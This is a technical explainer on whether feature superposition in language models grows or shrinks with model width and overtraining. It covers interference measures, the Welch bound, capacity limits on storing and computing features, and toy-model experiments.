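# Does feature superposition grow or shrink as language models get larger and train longer?

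## What superposition and overtraining are, and what "more superposition" can mean

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. The extra features fit because their representations overlap, which causes some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small networks trained on artificial data, and many researchers now see superposition as a main reason language models are hard to interpret. Since then, developers have built wider models and trained them on far more text per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Whether those changes increase or reduce the overlap depends a good deal on what one measures.

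### Three features in two dimensions

For each token it reads (a word or a piece of one), a language model produces a list of numbers at every layer, called the layer's activations. A list of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, and m is called the width. *K2-Horizon* (Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096.

Most work treats a feature as a direction in this space. When the property is present, the network adds an arrow along that direction, and the arrow is longer if the property holds more strongly. The activations are the sum of all the arrows. A later layer reads a feature back by measuring how far the sum extends along that feature's direction. This is an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points to two kinds of exception, quantities that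 vary along curves and concepts that fill several dimensions.

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network gives each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, it can read every feature without interference, but it can store at most m features.

Three features can be represented in two dimensions as arrows of equal length, drawn from the centre of a flat sheet of paper and spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −1/2. Networks contain simple units, called ReLUs, that turn negative numbers into zero, so the readings become 1, 0 and 0. Each feature can therefore be recovered exactly when it appears alone. If two are present at strength 1, the readings before the ReLUs are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come out at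 half strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activations are identical to those for an empty input, so no reader can tell the two cases apart.

Superposition is therefore useful when features seldom occur together. Feature sparsity describes how few of all the features are active on a typical input, and E is the mean number active. Features in language are plausibly sparse, since any given sentence leaves out most of the things a text could mention.

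### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers proposed superposition to explain an earlier observation that many neurons respond to unrelated things. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer that applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interventions on it shift the model's behaviour on both. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature.

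A layer that stores more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without storing more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many dimensions as features, where the random starting weights can put several features on one neuron and training then leaves them there. The computation a network performs can also make its neurons polysemantic. For example, a small network can multiply x by y by working with x + y and x − y, so its neurons respond to mixtures of the two inputs even though there are only two things to represent.

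The post's view is still that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, which seems a fair guess. But a larger model with more polysemantic neurons doesn't necessarily have more superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stored fewer features than dimensions, all perpendicular, a suitable rotation would align each feature with its own axis. No rotation can do that when there are more features than axes. Dictionary learning instead looks for a list of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, such that a few of them at a time add up to the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate one-layer network with many more units, or latents, than the activations have dimensions. It computes a value for every latent, nearly all of them zero, then multiplies each nonzero value by that latent's learned direction and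 sums the results. Training pushes this sum to match the original activations closely while keeping the number of active latents small. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, but the match is loose, since an SAE can split one feature among several latents. Elhage and colleagues saw an advantage in applying such methods to an already trained model, because this leaves its performance unchanged, whereas building a model without superposition would probably make it perform worse.

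### Overtraining

The computing power needed for training grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and a longer run. The compute-optimal ratio is the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss, or prediction error, for that budget. The standard reference is Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, includes this figure in a table of such ratios.

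Overtraining means going far beyond that ratio. An overtrained model keeps improving on new text, unlike an overfitted model, which memorises its training data and gets worse on new text. The developer could have reached a lower loss by using the same computing power to train a larger model, but the smaller one is cheaper to run.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which complicates counting their parameters. Their layers contain many alternative blocks, and a router sends each token through only a few. The total number of parameters can therefore be ten or thirty times the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. The table uses the developers' own figures from *K2-Horizon*, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025), and second-hand figures for Alibaba's Qwen3 from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

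| Model | Parameters, total / active | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | 15.5 | 484 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 30.5B / 3.3B | 36T | 1,180 | 10,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284B / 13B | 32T | 113 | 2,460 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 379B / 23.6B | 15.1T | 40 | 640 |
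| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (2026) | 37.4B / 4.7B | 21.9T | 585 | 4,700 |
| K2-Horizon 7B, dense (2026) | 9.0B / 6.9B | 21.9T | 2,440 | 3,160 |

(The K2-Horizon active counts leave out the matrices that translate tokens into activations and back, so even the dense model, which has no experts, has two figures.)

The two largest models in the table are close to the 2022 optimum of 20 tokens per parameter when counted by total parameters, but 24 and 34 times above it when counted by active parameters. That ratio comes from a dense model, and neither count translates it cleanly to mixtures of experts. The small models are far above it by any count. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025.

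Adding experts also complicates the question of superposition, because it increases a model's parameter count without increasing its width. The K2-Horizon model with 37 billion parameters has a width of 2,560, the same as the dense model with 5 billion parameters in its family.

### Four quantities and a pressure

Someone who asks whether a larger model has "more superposition" could mean any of four things.

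The most literal meaning of "more superposition" is more features per dimension, which is the number of represented features divided by the width. In the drawing on the sheet of paper it is 3/2. The count depends on how accurately a feature must be recovered to qualify as represented, and on the method used to recover it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that point in opposite directions along a single line. If both are rare, a readout with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, which gives two features in one dimension. The best linear readout, applied to the same model weights, never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

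Overlap depends only on the angle between two feature directions. It is the squared cosine of that angle, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for parallel or opposite ones, and 1/4 for any pair in the drawing. Researchers can report the average overlap across all pairs or the largest overlap of any pair, and one can change without the other.

Crosstalk is what the overlap does on a given input. With directions of unit length, the reading of feature i is

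rᵢ = fᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ fⱼ

where fᵢ is the true strength of the feature, cᵢⱼ is the cosine between directions i and j, and the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is the crosstalk. Features that are absent contribute nothing to it, so crosstalk depends on how many features are active together as well as on the angles.

The last of the four is unrepresented features, which would lower the loss if the model stored them well, but which it stores badly or not at all. They are the hardest to observe because, by definition, they leave little trace in the activations.

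An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose the width doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the number of stored features triples from 10,000 to 30,000, while 20 other features remain active on a typical input, each at strength 1. Suppose also that the feature directions are random. The average squared cosine between two directions is then one divided by the width, however many directions there are. If the contributions to the crosstalk are positive as often as negative, the mean square of the crosstalk is the sum of their mean squares, which is 20 times the average squared cosine.

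| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 10 | 15 |
| Average overlap | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Mean square of crosstalk | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Typical error in a reading of 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The larger model packs its features 50% more densely, yet each feature is easier to read. Superposition has grown by the first measure but shrunk by the others. This result depends on the number of active features. If that had also tripled, to 60, the mean squared crosstalk would have risen to 0.03 even though the overlap had halved.

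In this example, the number of unrepresented features depends on how many features would be useful to each model. If the same 100,000 would be useful to both, the number left out falls from 90,000 in the smaller model to 70,000 in the larger one. But the larger model may be capable enough to use features that were useless to the smaller one. If 200,000 features would be useful to it, it leaves out 170,000.

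Pressure toward superposition is the net reduction in loss a model can get by representing more features with more crosstalk. It links the last two quantities because representing another feature leaves one fewer unrepresented but adds crosstalk. Suppose the two features on a single line from the earlier example are each present, independently, one time in a hundred. If a model stores only the first and always reads the second as absent, its expected squared error is 0.01. If it stores both on the line, pointing opposite ways, it makes an error only when both are present, and the expected squared error drops to 0.0002. If each feature were present half the time, the two options would have the same expected error, and there would be no pressure toward superposition.

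Comparing the pressure toward superposition between models makes sense only at an equal level of packing, for instance by asking what each model would gain if it started with no overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that a trained model should sit at the level of superposition where slightly more or less makes no difference to the loss. At that level, the gain from further packing is zero in every model, however strong the pressure.

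### Why intuition points both ways

Superposition might shrink as models get larger because wider models have more dimensions for representing features. Directions in a wider space are closer to perpendicular on average, so a given set of features interferes less. With enough width, every feature could have its own dimension, and features would no longer need to overlap.

Larger models gain less room for features than their parameter counts suggest. From the smallest K2-Horizon model to the largest, total parameters grow about 350-fold, but width grows only fourfold, from 1,536 to 6,144. The rest of the growth comes from more layers and, mostly, more experts.

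The argument that superposition grows is that larger models trained on more data have more features to represent. A more capable model makes finer distinctions, and more data makes rarer things learnable. A fact that appears once in a billion tokens appears about 1,400 times in a training run the size of Chinchilla's and about 33,000 times in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example: language models have learned about several of them, though their names probably make up well under one in a million tokens. Rare features also cause the least interference when stored in superposition, because they seldom occur at the same time as other features.

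Larger models have more dimensions and more features, and we can't tell by intuition alone which grows faster. In overtraining, the width stays fixed while additional tokens keep adding features worth learning. The model can then pack the new features in more densely, leave them out, or drop less useful ones to make space. Only the first option increases the number of features per dimension, though the pressure to pack would rise in all three cases.

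## How many features a given width can hold: the mathematics

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap, but the minimum overlap that geometry requires is small. Tighter limits come from how many features are active at once and how many the network must compute as well as store.

### The Welch bound

Let n be the number of features and m the width. When n is larger than m, the average overlap between two different feature directions is at least

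(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper on signals. Shi and colleagues give a short proof using the n-by-n matrix of cosines between all pairs of directions. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to n. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and these also add up to n. The squares of m numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest total when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m × (n/m)², or n²/m. The squared entries of the matrix have the same total. The diagonal accounts for n of it, so the squares of the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/m − n. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives the bound.

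For three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1/4, which the three arrows at 120 degrees reach. As n grows, (n − m)/(n − 1) approaches 1, so the bound approaches 1/m. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the bound is half of 1/m with twice as many features as dimensions, 90% of 1/m with ten times as many, and 99% of 1/m with 100,000 features.

Once a space is this full, the minimum average overlap depends almost entirely on the width. A space with an average overlap of 1/768 could hold 100,000 features or 100 billion. The minimum also halves when the width doubles, even if the number of features per dimension rises.

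### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Random directions come close to this minimum. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random directions lies along an axis, the cosine between them is one coordinate of the second. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/m, and the average overlap, or squared cosine, is therefore also 1/m. For 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, this is within 1% of the minimum. The typical cosine is about 1/√768, or 0.036, which is about two degrees from perpendicular.

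Some pairs will be closer than that. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random directions follow a bell curve around 90 degrees as the dimension grows, with a spread proportional to 1/√m. The chance that a given cosine exceeds t is therefore roughly e^(−mt²/2). Among n other directions, the expected number with a cosine above t is about n·e^(−mt²/2). This falls to one when

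t = √(2 ln n / m)

which is roughly the largest cosine a direction has with any of the n others.

The formula slightly overestimates, because the tail of the bell curve is a little thinner than e^(−mt²/2). The squared cosine follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (m − 1)/2, so one can get an exact answer by computing the expected maximum numerically. The table compares 100,000 features in 768 dimensions with 10 trillion features in 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 70B. Ten trillion is a generous guess, on the order of one feature per token in a large training run.

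| | 100,000 features, width 768 | 10 trillion features, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 130 | 1.2 billion |
| Average overlap | 0.0013 | 0.00012 |
| Largest cosine, by the formula | 0.173 | 0.085 |
| Largest cosine, exact calculation | 0.163 | 0.083 |

The wider space holds 100 million times as many features, yet each feature is only half as close to its nearest neighbour. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of features but the width itself.

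The formula can also be solved for the number of random directions that fit under a chosen limit on the largest cosine. This number grows exponentially with the width, though slowly at first. If the limit is about 0.1, a width of 768 has room for only about a hundred random directions, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular ones available. A width of 8,192 has room for about 5 × 10¹⁸.

The formula describes the nearest neighbour of one typical feature. The closest pair in the collection is closer still, because there are about n²/2 pairs. By Cai and colleagues' results, its cosine is about √(4 ln n / m), which is 0.24 and 0.12 for the two cases in the table. Designed directions can have a smaller maximum cosine than random ones. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) constructs sets of m², m³ or any other fixed power of m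 directions in which every cosine is at most a constant divided by √m. This removes the logarithm, but no arrangement could lower the average overlap much.

### Crosstalk depends on how many features are active

Even if each pair of features overlaps only slightly, a model may not be able to read them accurately, because the crosstalk from all the active features adds up. If feature directions are random in m dimensions and E features are active at strength 1, the variance of the crosstalk is about E/m. This variance doesn't depend on the total number of features, n, but checking all n features gives crosstalk n chances to cause an error.

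Suppose we count a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 1/2. With 20 features active, crosstalk in the table's narrower space has a typical size of √(20/768), or 0.16. We would detect nearly all of the 20 active features, but we would also count about 100 absent ones as present. In the wider space, the typical size is 0.05, and we would almost certainly make no mistakes among 10 trillion features.

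If 100 features are active in the wider space, the overlaps stay the same, but the typical crosstalk rises to 0.11, and about 30 million absent features give readings above 1/2. Adding features to the dictionary causes little extra interference if they are rare enough to leave E unchanged, but having more of them active at once causes a lot.

### Recovering the active features

Even when such a reader fails, the activations may still determine which features are present. There are about 2²⁷⁰ ways to choose 20 features out of 100,000, so activations that distinguish all of them must carry about 270 bits. In general, distinguishing every set of k active features out of n takes close to k log₂(n/k) bits. If each dimension carries a limited number of bits, the width must grow in proportion to this total.

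Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides a method that gets by with a width of this order. Researchers in that field showed in 2006 that for suitable directions, such as random ones, a width of

m of order k log(n/k)

is enough to recover any k active features exactly. The method searches through all the combinations of features that would produce the observed activations, and picks the one whose strengths have the smallest total absolute value.

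A network layer can't run such a search in one step. It can measure the activations along a fixed direction and apply a simple function such as a ReLU to the result. Two papers from 2026 calculate how this restriction limits the number of features a given width can hold. Their answers differ because they are based on different guarantees.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, required one linear readout to work on every possible combination of k active features. The error is largest when the active features' cosines with the feature being read all have the same sign, so that they add up instead of partly cancelling. Keeping every cosine below ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε, and random directions achieve this for n features at a width of about 4k² ln(n)/ε². Garg and colleagues also proved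 that no choice of directions and readouts does much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k).

They found that adding a ReLU and a bias doesn't change this growth rate. This is consistent with the example of two features on a single line, where a ReLU made both readable, because that readout fails when both features are present and the growth rate is for readouts guaranteed to work on every combination.

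Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked only that the readout work with high probability for a given set of active features. With random directions, strengths of at most 1 and no other noise, all n readings are correct to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

This grows in proportion to k instead of k², which makes a large difference at realistic sizes. The next table compares the three results for 20 active features, with an allowed error of 1/2 for the linear readouts and a 1% chance of failure for Vompa's result.

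| Guarantee | 100,000 features | 10 trillion features |
|---|---|---|
| Search, every combination (k ln(n/k), before an unspecified constant) | 170 | 540 |
| Linear readout, a given combination (Vompa) | 2,700 | 5,600 |
| Linear readout, every combination (Garg and colleagues) | 74,000 | 192,000 |

The search needs a width that is some unspecified multiple of the figures given for it, so those figures show only how the requirement grows. The widths for the two linear readouts are sufficient, but smaller ones may work in practice. Typical inputs are probably the better guide for a language model, because failing on combinations that hardly ever occur does little harm. However, neither the co-occurrence of real features nor a model's directions are random. If features that often appear together also have overlapping directions, crosstalk will be worse than Vompa's condition suggests.

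When many features are active and every combination of them must be recoverable, recovering them by search requires much less width than a linear readout does, so a model could in principle store features that no linear readout can find. Vompa points out that transformers can decode iteratively over several layers. A standard SAE computes each latent from one linear measurement and a simple function, so it might miss features packed that densely.

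The standard for a successful reading matters as much as the method. One standard is the share of a feature's variance that a linear readout explains. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a bound in Shi and colleagues implies that the average share is at most m/n, which is below 1% for 100,000 features in 768 dimensions. A rare feature is absent from nearly every input, and crosstalk gives it a small nonzero reading on each of those inputs. Together these errors far exceed the feature's own variance. A threshold removes them, so the same readings can identify the active features correctly. Scoring linear probes by explained variance could therefore make a space full of usable features appear to have almost no superposition.

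Heavy overlap between feature directions also doesn't prove heavy crosstalk, unless the feature and readout vectors all have lengths close to 1. Garg and colleagues describe an arrangement in which every feature's vector contains the same long component, so any two features point almost the same way. A readout nearly perpendicular to that component still separates them.

### Storing features and computing with them

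A layer that receives 10 trillion readable features can't use them all because, as Garg and colleagues note, it has only as many readouts as neurons. A network must also compute its features before it can store them, and computing them is much more demanding than storing them.

Theorists usually study computation in superposition with the logical AND. Given the features "in French" and "about law", a layer might compute a third feature that is present only when both are. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the input features and sets the neuron's bias so that it activates only when at least two of them are present. A linear readout then estimates the AND of a particular pair by averaging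 all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but the errors are small on average when few features are active.

With this method, one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs among n features using about √n neurons, even if the inputs are in superposition. This estimate omits powers of log n, which can be enormous. For the version where the inputs are not in superposition, Shi and colleagues put the omitted factor at 25 billion for a million features. The result describes how the number of neurons required grows with n, but it can't be used to estimate the size of a practical network.

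Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues address this by alternating the computing layers with layers that reduce the crosstalk. A network of width m can then emulate a sparse logical circuit with about m^1.5 features at each step, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They informally estimate that a layer can both store and compute with closer to m² features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. Suppose an architecture can be set to compute any ordered list of F different ANDs by changing its parameters. The same F ANDs can be ordered in F! ways, and each order needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(F!) bits, which is of order F log F. A layer that connects m neurons to m others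 has m² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features.

Without its constant factor, the limit of m²/log₂ m is about 62,000 at a width of 768 and 5 million at a width of 8,192. The wider layer could store 10 trillion sparse features but compute only millions. Adler and Shavit built networks that come close to this limit. These compute F AND operations exactly with about √F × log F neurons, and later layers can use the outputs without errors building up.

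Shi and colleagues explain why √n neurons can compute all pairs of n features, about n²/2 of them, without breaking this limit. "All pairs" is a single, regular task that takes few bits to specify, whereas Adler and Shavit's networks must be able to compute any list in any order. Much of what a language model learns, such as which author wrote which book, follows no rule that would shorten the list, so the limit set by the parameters seems more relevant to that kind of knowledge.

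### What doubling the width allows

| Quantity | Change when the width doubles |
|---|---|
| Minimum average overlap, in a full space | Halves |
| Crosstalk variance, same number active | Halves |
| Active features a linear readout tolerates, same n | Doubles for a given combination, grows about 1.4-fold for every combination |
| Features it can store, same number active | Roughly squares |
| Circuit features per step (Hänni and colleagues) | Grows about 2.8-fold |
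| Limit on computed features per layer (Adler and Shavit) | Grows just under fourfold |

Doubling the width quadruples the parameters in a layer, so the number of features it can compute grows faster than the width. A model that used all of this capacity would have nearly twice as many features per dimension after each doubling, and the average overlap between features would halve. If the number of active features also doubled, the crosstalk variance would stay the same.

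Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features depends on parameter bits and applies to any architecture, so extra experts raise it. The 37-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has about seven times as many parameters as the dense model of the same width, so its limit on computed features per dimension is several times higher. Overtraining adds no width or parameters, so it can only fill capacity the model already has.

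Wider models may also gain more from superposition. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed a small network that compresses its input features into m dimensions and reconstructs them by cubing each linear reading. The network can reduce its loss by an amount proportional to m if the feature directions are perpendicular and to m³ if they overlap, so doubling the width doubles the reduction in the first case and multiplies it by eight in the second. Without the cubing, overlap gives no such advantage. The m³ result requires more than m³ equally important features, each present in fewer than about one in m³ inputs. The pressure toward superposition grows with width in this model partly because there are always more rare features to represent, which may not be true of real text.

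### Capacity and use

These results all concern what some choice of directions and weights could achieve. They rule out the idea that language models are too narrow to store huge numbers of sparse features, but they don't show that training finds such arrangements or that a wider model uses its extra capacity.

The number of features that can be read from a model's activations can exceed the number the model uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes the ANDs of all pairs of its inputs readable. A probe that detects "French and about law" in a model's activations may therefore have found a by-product that no later layer uses.

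Experiments that Shi and colleagues review show that whether a network appears to compute in superposition can depend on its training objective. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It reached a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the setup accidentally mixed the features in the training target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

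Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the experiment without the mixing. When they trained on squared error, the network handled half of the 100 features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it handled all of them, with five to seven neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features on each neuron. The network could have implemented this shared solution in both cases, but training reached it only with the fourth-power loss.

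## Toy models: how width and sparsity change what a network stores

A network may have room for a feature and still not store it. To see which features a network learns to store, researchers use toy models, networks small enough to inspect completely. They train these models on artificial data whose features they chose. They can then count the stored features, measure the angles between them, and change the width or sparsity while keeping everything else the same.

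### Ignored, shared or alone

The standard toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list x through a layer of width m, smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W gives the direction for feature i, and the column's length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The network uses the same matrix to read the features back. If the learned bias b is slightly negative, the ReLU sets small amounts of crosstalk to zero. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared error weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ.

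Without the ReLU, a network of width m stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, what it stores also depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of width 5 on 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the top five. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing opposite ways, and the most important ones did so later.

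To map the boundaries between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often both were present. The network can store either feature alone, or both in opposite directions along the same line.

The costs are easy to work out. Suppose each feature is present with probability p and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both, it makes an error only when both are present, and it then misreads each by the strength of the weaker one. The expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6. Storing both is therefore better when

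p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, this means each must be present less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the limit is 16%.

Elhage and colleagues plot the best option against importance and sparsity in a phase diagram with three regions. In one, the network ignores the second feature; in another, it gives that feature the whole dimension; and in the third, the two features share the dimension. Their trained networks showed the same regions. The weights jump at each boundary because the arrangement with the lowest loss changes there.

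Elhage and colleagues also studied width, using 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As long as there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of stored features. The number of features per dimension depended on how rare the features were, but it stayed at exactly two over a wide range of sparsity, with the features in opposite pairs. At other sparsities, the features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

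### Sharing out a limited capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain these outcomes by treating dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i, whose vector is wᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair of equal length, and 0 for an ignored feature. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the width.

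At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Otherwise, the network could improve by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less than this amount, and a full dimension if even the last would reduce it by more. Features share dimensions only if added capacity has diminishing returns. If each increase in a feature's capacity makes the next one more valuable, the best allocation gives every feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

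Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that computes with its features as well as storing them. The network must output a weighted sum of the squares of all n features, using only m neurons, each of which squares a mixture of the inputs. Mixing lets the network cover more features, but also adds products of different features that don't belong in the output. These products matter less when the features are rarely present together.

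The result depends on the kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Rarer features have higher kurtosis. For strengths spread evenly on both sides of zero, k = 1.8/p. Returns diminish when k is above 3, so features can share dimensions only if each is present less than 60% of the time. A feature of importance v then shares dimensions if

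2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a cut-off that depends on the width. More important features get a dimension each, and less important ones get nothing. If features are present 1% of the time, k is 180, and the range in which they share covers a factor of 90 in importance.

Widening the network lowers λ. Some features that shared dimensions get their own, and some less important features that the network had ignored are now stored in shared dimensions. If the importance of the ith feature is proportional to 1/i and each feature is present 1% of the time, the formulas give about 20 stored features per dimension, with 22% of the dimensions reserved for single features. Both figures stay the same as width grows, until the network stores every feature. After that, extra width only spreads the same features over more dimensions, so the number of features per dimension falls.

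The exact boundaries depend on the network. Scherlis and colleagues found that features share dimensions over a narrower range of importance in their model than in Elhage and colleagues' model. In the latter model, with six features in three dimensions, a feature sometimes shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The boundaries therefore can't be carried over to language models, but the budget argument doesn't depend on the details of either network.

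### Turning superposition up and down

These experiments changed the amount of superposition by changing the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) kept the data the same and varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They used the network of Elhage and colleagues, with features that were equally important but differed in frequency, and with one feature active on average. With enough weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. Negative weight decay, which in their version pulls the length of every feature's vector toward 1, produced strong superposition, in which the network stored practically all the features.

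Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from unrepresented features. It roughly equals the sum of their frequencies times the average squared strength of an active feature. Widening the network therefore helps more when the features it adds are more common. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

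Under strong superposition, the network represents almost all features, and the loss comes from crosstalk between them. By the Welch bound, the average overlap between features can't be much lower than 1/m, where m is the network's width, and the loss scales with this overlap. Liu and colleagues trained networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on 10,240 features, using three quite different patterns of feature frequency. They fitted the loss as proportional to 1/m^a and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. The loss was also lower than under weak superposition at the same width.

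This rule fails when frequencies are very uneven. The networks kept the overlaps close to the minimum for roughly the m²/2 most frequent features and crowded the rest together. If the crowded features dominate the loss, it falls in proportion to the total frequency of everything beyond the first m²/2 features, which gives an exponent of 2(α − 1). Across their runs, Liu and colleagues found that

a ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

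The exponent therefore stays at 1 until α reaches 1.5, and then rises. They observed this rule in the results and explained its two extremes, but couldn't derive the point of transition between them. In further runs with 1,000 features and widths of 50 to 150, where m²/2 exceeds the number of features, the exponent stayed near 1 for small α but rose less steeply than the rule predicts for large α.

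"Strong superposition" here means that the network stores nearly all the features, so the number of features per dimension falls as the network gets wider. With 10,240 features, the ratio is 80 at a width of 128 and 10 at a width of 1,024, and the overlap and crosstalk fall too. Liu and colleagues conclude from measurements that real language models are in the strong regime. In the toy model, though, the negative weight decay caused strong superposition, which leaves open when a network would store every feature without that weight decay.

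### The transition from partial to full representation

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied that question by training the same kind of network without weight decay, mostly on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features.

Narrow networks stored some features as vectors of length around 1 and shrank the vectors of the rest almost to zero. Nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As width increased, the networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored all of them. Guo and colleagues call the two phases partial and full representation.

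Both phases involve superposition, since the network stored more features than it had dimensions at every width tested. It could do so because, as with two rare features on a single line, placing another feature opposite a stored one does harm only when both are present. In this model, some pressure toward superposition therefore remains until the width reaches the number of features.

The critical width determines whether storing all the features is worthwhile. The argument compares the loss from ignoring a feature with the loss from storing it.

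A feature that the network ignores adds its average squared value to the loss. Guo and colleagues used strengths between 0 and 2, with an average square of 4/3, and each feature is present in a fraction E/n of inputs. Ignoring a feature therefore adds about (4/3)E/n to the loss at any width.

A stored feature suffers from crosstalk, which has a mean square of about (4/3)E/m if the network stores everything. On any input nearly all the features are absent, so the network needs a threshold high enough to silence thousands of false readings. The best threshold is about √(2 ln(n/E)) times the typical size of the crosstalk. It also lowers the readings of features that are present. The network can compensate by lengthening the vectors, but that multiplies a reading whereas the threshold subtracts from it, so strong features come out too high and weak ones too low. The error that remains costs,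 per feature,

(2/3) × E²/(nm) × ln(n/E)

This equals the cost of ignoring the feature when m = ½E ln(n/E). But storing another feature also adds crosstalk to all the features already stored, which doubles the true cost of the last one. The network should therefore store everything once the width reaches

m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

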